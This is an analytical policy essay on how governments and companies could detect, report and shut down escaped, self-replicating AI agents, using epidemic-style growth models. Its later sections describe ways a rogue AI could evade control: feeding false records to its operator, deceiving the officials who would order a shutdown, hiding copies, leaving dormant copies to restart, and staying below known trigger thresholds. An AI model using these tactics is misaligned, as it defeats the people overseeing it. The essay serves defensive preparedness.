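In July 2026, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems eight days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face. In eight days, a foothold would grow about 6-fold if it doubled every three days, or about 2-fold if it doubled every seven. Detection can be much faster inside a company. One developer's monitor checks its agents' work within 30 minutes of the end of a session, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. But such a monitor can't detect copies on other people's machines, and if an agent worked for days in a single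 session, its work could go unchecked until the session ended.

Attribution was slow too. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and found out only when OpenAI told it four days later. Tracing a stolen model, or one that anyone can download, would probably take longer, because no company would be able to come forward.

There is no comparable record for decision and execution, because no government is publicly known to have ordered the shutdown of an escaped AI system. The closest thing to an estimate is an analysis of American law by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. They describe six steps, from the most precise to the least:

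| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
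| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and network companies | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup generators start, or the AI runs abroad |

If officials tried these steps one at a time and gave each of the first five 3 days to work, they would reach the last one after 15 days. By then the foothold would be 32 times larger if it doubled every 3 days, and 4.4 times larger if it doubled every 7. British officials faced the same difficulty in March 2020, when they would have had to wait at least 9 days to see whether mild measures were working.

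The last step, cutting the power to an escaped AI, would probably be slow in any case. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not stop the AI either, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Cutting the power would also fail if the AI could move to other machines before the order arrived, so it would suit a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials had already located.

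### Reporting deadlines

California law requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation, National Law Review reports.

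New York set a shorter limit of 72 hours, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state's financial regulator will enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice allows 5 days for a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Draft guidance on high-risk systems sets limits of 15, 10 and 2 days,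 depending on severity. Summaries of European law, such as RSM's, often give these limits, but the European Commission (2025) states in the guidance that it does not cover general-purpose models.

| Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Growth by the deadline, doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | In force | 4.4-fold | 32-fold |
| California, 24 hours (imminent danger to people) | In force | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
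| EU code, 5 days (security breach) | In force for companies that signed | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| New York, 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |

A developer can close accounts within minutes of finding a problem, before it files a report. The reporting deadline matters when the response depends on someone else, because a cloud company can't search for copies it hasn't heard about. The deadline also runs only from discovery. If a developer took eight days to notice a foothold of 100 copies and another 15 to report it, the foothold would grow to about 975 copies at a 7-day doubling time, and the example team could still remove them. At a 3-day doubling time, it would grow to about 20,000, nearly five times the containment threshold.

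California's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap than its reporting deadline does. The law counts a loss of control or the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A foothold that was growing quietly and had injured nobody might not meet either condition, even though a response would be easiest at that stage.

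### Who can order a shutdown

Officials in several countries take the risk seriously but have not settled who would act on it. In February 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the government's register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another minister, asked how preparation for such scenarios was coordinated across government, described research programmes but named no coordinating mechanism (Parallel Parliament). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had concluded five months earlier that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

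In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch", a mechanism for shutting systems down in an emergency. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the objection that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States. That is a good argument against relying on a national switch but a weaker one against having it, since a rogue AI could also run on British machines.

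President Trump was more confident, saying that "we always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The analysis by Colgan and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for electricity. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require kill switches. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

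California has proposed the most far-reaching measures. In November 2026 its government published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require developers to have a tested way of carrying one out, and widen incident reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These are not yet law. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, which at least includes them in an existing emergency system.

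Few of these plans specify what would trigger a response. Developers' safety policies mostly cover what a company will do when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, with less on what it will do if copies are already running elsewhere. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures.

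*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes two kinds of response. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast, would deal with accidents such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. Against an AI that resists control, authorities would use a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring authorisation. The distinction makes sense because an adversary could learn to avoid or exploit an automatic rule. But waiting for each authorisation does the most harm when an AI's foothold is growing fast, so that case may need some automatic measures too.

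### What officials did in an exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested how people might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which a total of 50 people played senior members of the US government. Seventeen worked in government or had done so before, and the rest were analysts. Players first learned that a large cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

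Not knowing who was responsible made it hard to choose between two incompatible responses. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down the affected systems and no plan for doing so.

Participants did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could take these in the first week without waiting for attribution. In the 3-day example, a week is almost half the available time.

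The scenario began with deaths and national disruption, so the exercises can't show how officials would react to a small foothold, such as whether they would call an emergency meeting over 100 copies on rented servers. The organisers chose the one-week gap before attribution, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. They also didn't ask participants to forecast the number of agents, so the exercises provide no evidence about exponential growth bias.

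### Where a foothold differs from an outbreak

Unlike a virus, a capable AI might read the defenders' plans and change its behaviour to get around them. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, an agent feeds false records to the company that runs it while gaining access to a few hundred organisations over several weeks. They also warn that an AI might persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown.

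An AI that got better at hiding would make its growth look slower than it was, because defenders would find a shrinking share of its copies. Undercounting leaves the apparent doubling time unchanged only while that share stays constant. If the true number of copies doubled every 3 days while the share that defenders could see halved every 6 days, the visible number would double only every 6 days. Officials working from the visible number would think each doubling took twice as long as it really did, even if they calculated correctly.

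Gruetzemacher also warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them once authorities relaxed their measures. If responders removed 95 of 100 copies, the remaining five could grow back to 100 in 13 days at a 3-day doubling time, or 30 days at a 7-day one. Ebola responders wait a fixed period after the last case before declaring an outbreak over. That period is based on how long the disease takes to appear, and there is no equivalent for a dormant program.

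On the other hand, defenders can sometimes remove many copies at once, which health workers can't do with infections. A company can cancel a stolen credential everywhere, close a cloud account with thousands of copies on it, or send a patch to all its devices overnight. In these cases the assumption of 1,000 removals a day is wrong. A better model is that defenders remove a share of the copies each day, however many there are:

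dN/dt = (r − m)N

This model has no containment threshold, because a foothold of any size shrinks if the removal rate, m, is larger than the growth rate, r. Removing more than 21% of the copies each day is enough if they would otherwise double every 3 days, and 9.4% is enough if they would double every 7. A late start therefore makes the clean-up longer but not impossible. With an m of 0.40, which removes about a third of the copies a day, starting a week late adds almost 10 days to the clean-up if the doubling time is 3 days, and just over 2 days if it is 7.

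Which model applies therefore depends mainly on where the copies run. The epidemic model with a fixed capacity fits copies scattered across household devices whose owners have to be contacted separately. The model with a constant share fits agents that depend on one company's service, like those that attacked Hugging Face. A real foothold could include both, and closing the large accounts would then leave the copies that are hardest to find.

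Both models are less reliable when growth comes in jumps. If a rogue AI with 100 copies took over one cloud account and started 5,000 more in an afternoon, it would pass the fast-growth threshold that day. But the provider could remove all 5,000 new copies by closing the account. The number of separate places defenders have to clear may be a better measure of a foothold than the number of copies.

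Defenders would also use AI, which Gruetzemacher includes among the first responses to a hostile system. Suppose the team's capacity of 1,000 removals a day doubled every 7 days as the team added automated tools. A foothold that doubled every 3 days would then take about 28 days to outgrow the team, instead of 16, and one that doubled every 7 days would never outgrow it. This assumes that the defenders' AI is trustworthy, which they might doubt if the rogue copies ran on the same model.

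### The harm done by shutting systems down

Many companies now depend on AI for routine work, and a general shutdown could disrupt operations around the world. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, therefore argues that organisations need a plan for working without AI. The broadest measures could do far more harm. Cutting electricity to a region would endanger people on life support, and a long loss of digital systems could stop supplies of food and medicine.

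Narrow measures are much less harmful than broad ones. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that a network company can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. To choose, whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. An official who knows none of this can only order a broad measure or do nothing.

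Suppose officials can order a shutdown now or first investigate for a week, which would settle whether the alarm is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, C the harm done by a shutdown, and E the extra harm from starting the shutdown a week later if the alarm is real. Waiting avoids an unnecessary shutdown with probability 1 − p and causes the extra harm with probability p, so it is better when pE is less than (1 − p)C. If p is 20%, waiting is better as long as E is less than four times C.

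If a foothold is growing slowly, E would usually be small, so officials should investigate before they shut down anything important. If it is growing fast and is close to its threshold, E includes losing control of it, and even a 20% chance could justify a very disruptive order. Isolating suspicious machines during the investigation would reduce E without adding much to C, which makes it easier to wait before doing anything drastic.

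False alarms could be common. The monitor that miclchen describes reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. If such a monitor wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, then 10 million sessions over that period would produce 1,000 false alarms, or about 7 a day. No company would stop its service seven times a day, so an automatic response to a single alarm has to be minor, such as pausing one agent. A public emergency over a foothold that never grew could also make people take the next warning less seriously, a worry that also followed the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

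### Forecasts of AI progress

People who underestimate exponential growth might also have underestimated AI, and forecasts of AI test scores suggest that they did. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI models would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and forecasters with excellent records for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave an average of 8.6% and the forecasters 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

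These errors are not clear evidence of exponential growth bias. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Much of the gain on MATH also came from one new Google model, so the forecasters may have failed to foresee a breakthrough rather than misjudged the growth trend.

People have also overestimated AI, especially how soon it would change everyday work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists long after that. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but it was not yet true of programmers in general.

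In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers made this kind of mistake about their own work. They expected AI tools to save them 24% of their time on a set of tasks, and afterwards believed the tools had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show how useful they are now, but it does show that people who use AI every day can misjudge its effect.

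*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, overestimated how fast even test scores would rise. It described rapid progress towards AI that automates its own research. When the forecasters checked their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had expected. They understood compounding very well, so their error must have come from the growth rate they assumed.

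None of these forecasts covered the number of AI copies running outside anyone's control. As with COVID-19, governments have not published dated, checkable forecasts, so there is no record of what officials expected.

### Comparisons with February 2020

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the debate about AI to the first weeks of COVID-19. Schrittwieser argued that politicians and journalists had treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made it obvious, and that commentators were repeating the mistake by judging AI on its current errors. The evidence came partly from METR, which estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Schrittwieser extended the trend and expected models to handle eight-hour tasks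 by mid-2026. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with very wide uncertainty.

The same month, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay that tens of millions of people saw. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus and most others thought they were overreacting. He predicted that AI would soon disrupt most office work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay hype and objected that Shumer had offered little data on how reliable the systems were. He also pointed out that METR's measure covers mainly software tasks and requires success only half the time.

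Schrittwieser's comparison was right about the trend, and the later measurement supports it. Marcus's objection applies more to Shumer's prediction about jobs, since a model that fails at half its long tasks still needs someone to check its work. Schrittwieser and Shumer both work for companies that benefit if people expect rapid progress, although that doesn't make them wrong.

AI abilities grow more slowly than early epidemics, which weakens the comparison. With a doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows by about 2% during a week's delay, whereas COVID-19 cases grew 5-fold in a week before lockdowns. A government that took an extra week to write a law on AI would lose little, but one that took an extra month on every law could fall well behind. A foothold could grow much faster than the abilities of the models in it, so officials used to the pace of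 AI policy might not be ready for it.

The causes of growth differ too. A virus spreads without anyone deciding to fund it, while progress in AI has depended on companies buying more chips and hiring more researchers, and could slow if they stopped. A self-sustaining AI foothold would be more like the virus in this respect.

### What responders could borrow from epidemics

The easiest change would be to include growth data in incident reports. California's form has to include the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company, but not necessarily how many copies or machines were involved. Two dated counts would be enough for a first estimate of the doubling time. If a developer found 100 copies on Monday and 160 on Wednesday, the doubling time would be about 3 days. Officials could then write down the expected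 number of copies after each doubling, a method that improved forecasts in the COVID-19 experiments.

The first counts could mislead defenders, as early counts did in the DRC in May 2026. The second count might be higher only because more people were looking. Reports should therefore also include when each copy started, if the records show it. Start dates give a growth rate that depends less on how hard defenders searched that week.

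Agreeing on triggers beforehand also looks useful. Britain's livestock ban takes effect automatically at the first case of foot-and-mouth disease. Similarly, cloud companies could immediately search for further copies and suspend the accounts involved if anyone finds a developer's unreleased weights on outside hardware. A trigger based on the number of copies would need to be low. If officials waited for 1,000 copies in the example, they would have 23 days left if the number doubled every 7 days, but only 6 if it doubled every 3. An AI that knew the trigger number might try to stay below it, so some triggers should depend on the kind of event rather than the number of copies.

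Early measures should be easy to reverse. Suspending an account or isolating a server for a day does limited harm if the alarm is false. Planners also need to decide in advance who can lift a measure and when, which nobody had settled before British councils closed footpaths during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. With a rogue AI, lifting measures too early is also dangerous because dormant copies could restart.

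Surveillance would be most valuable before anyone knew of a foothold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, and recommends agreeing on responses before a threshold is crossed. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources. Colgan and colleagues point out that this would be easier for the large data centres that train models than for the smaller, more numerous sites that can run them.

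Monitoring can also fail when people look for the wrong thing, as in Ituri, where most laboratories were testing for another species of Ebola virus. Similarly, a company that monitors only its own agents would miss copies of a downloadable model running on rented servers. The first people to notice those copies might be a cloud provider's billing staff or a hospital's network administrator, and they would need to know whom to call.
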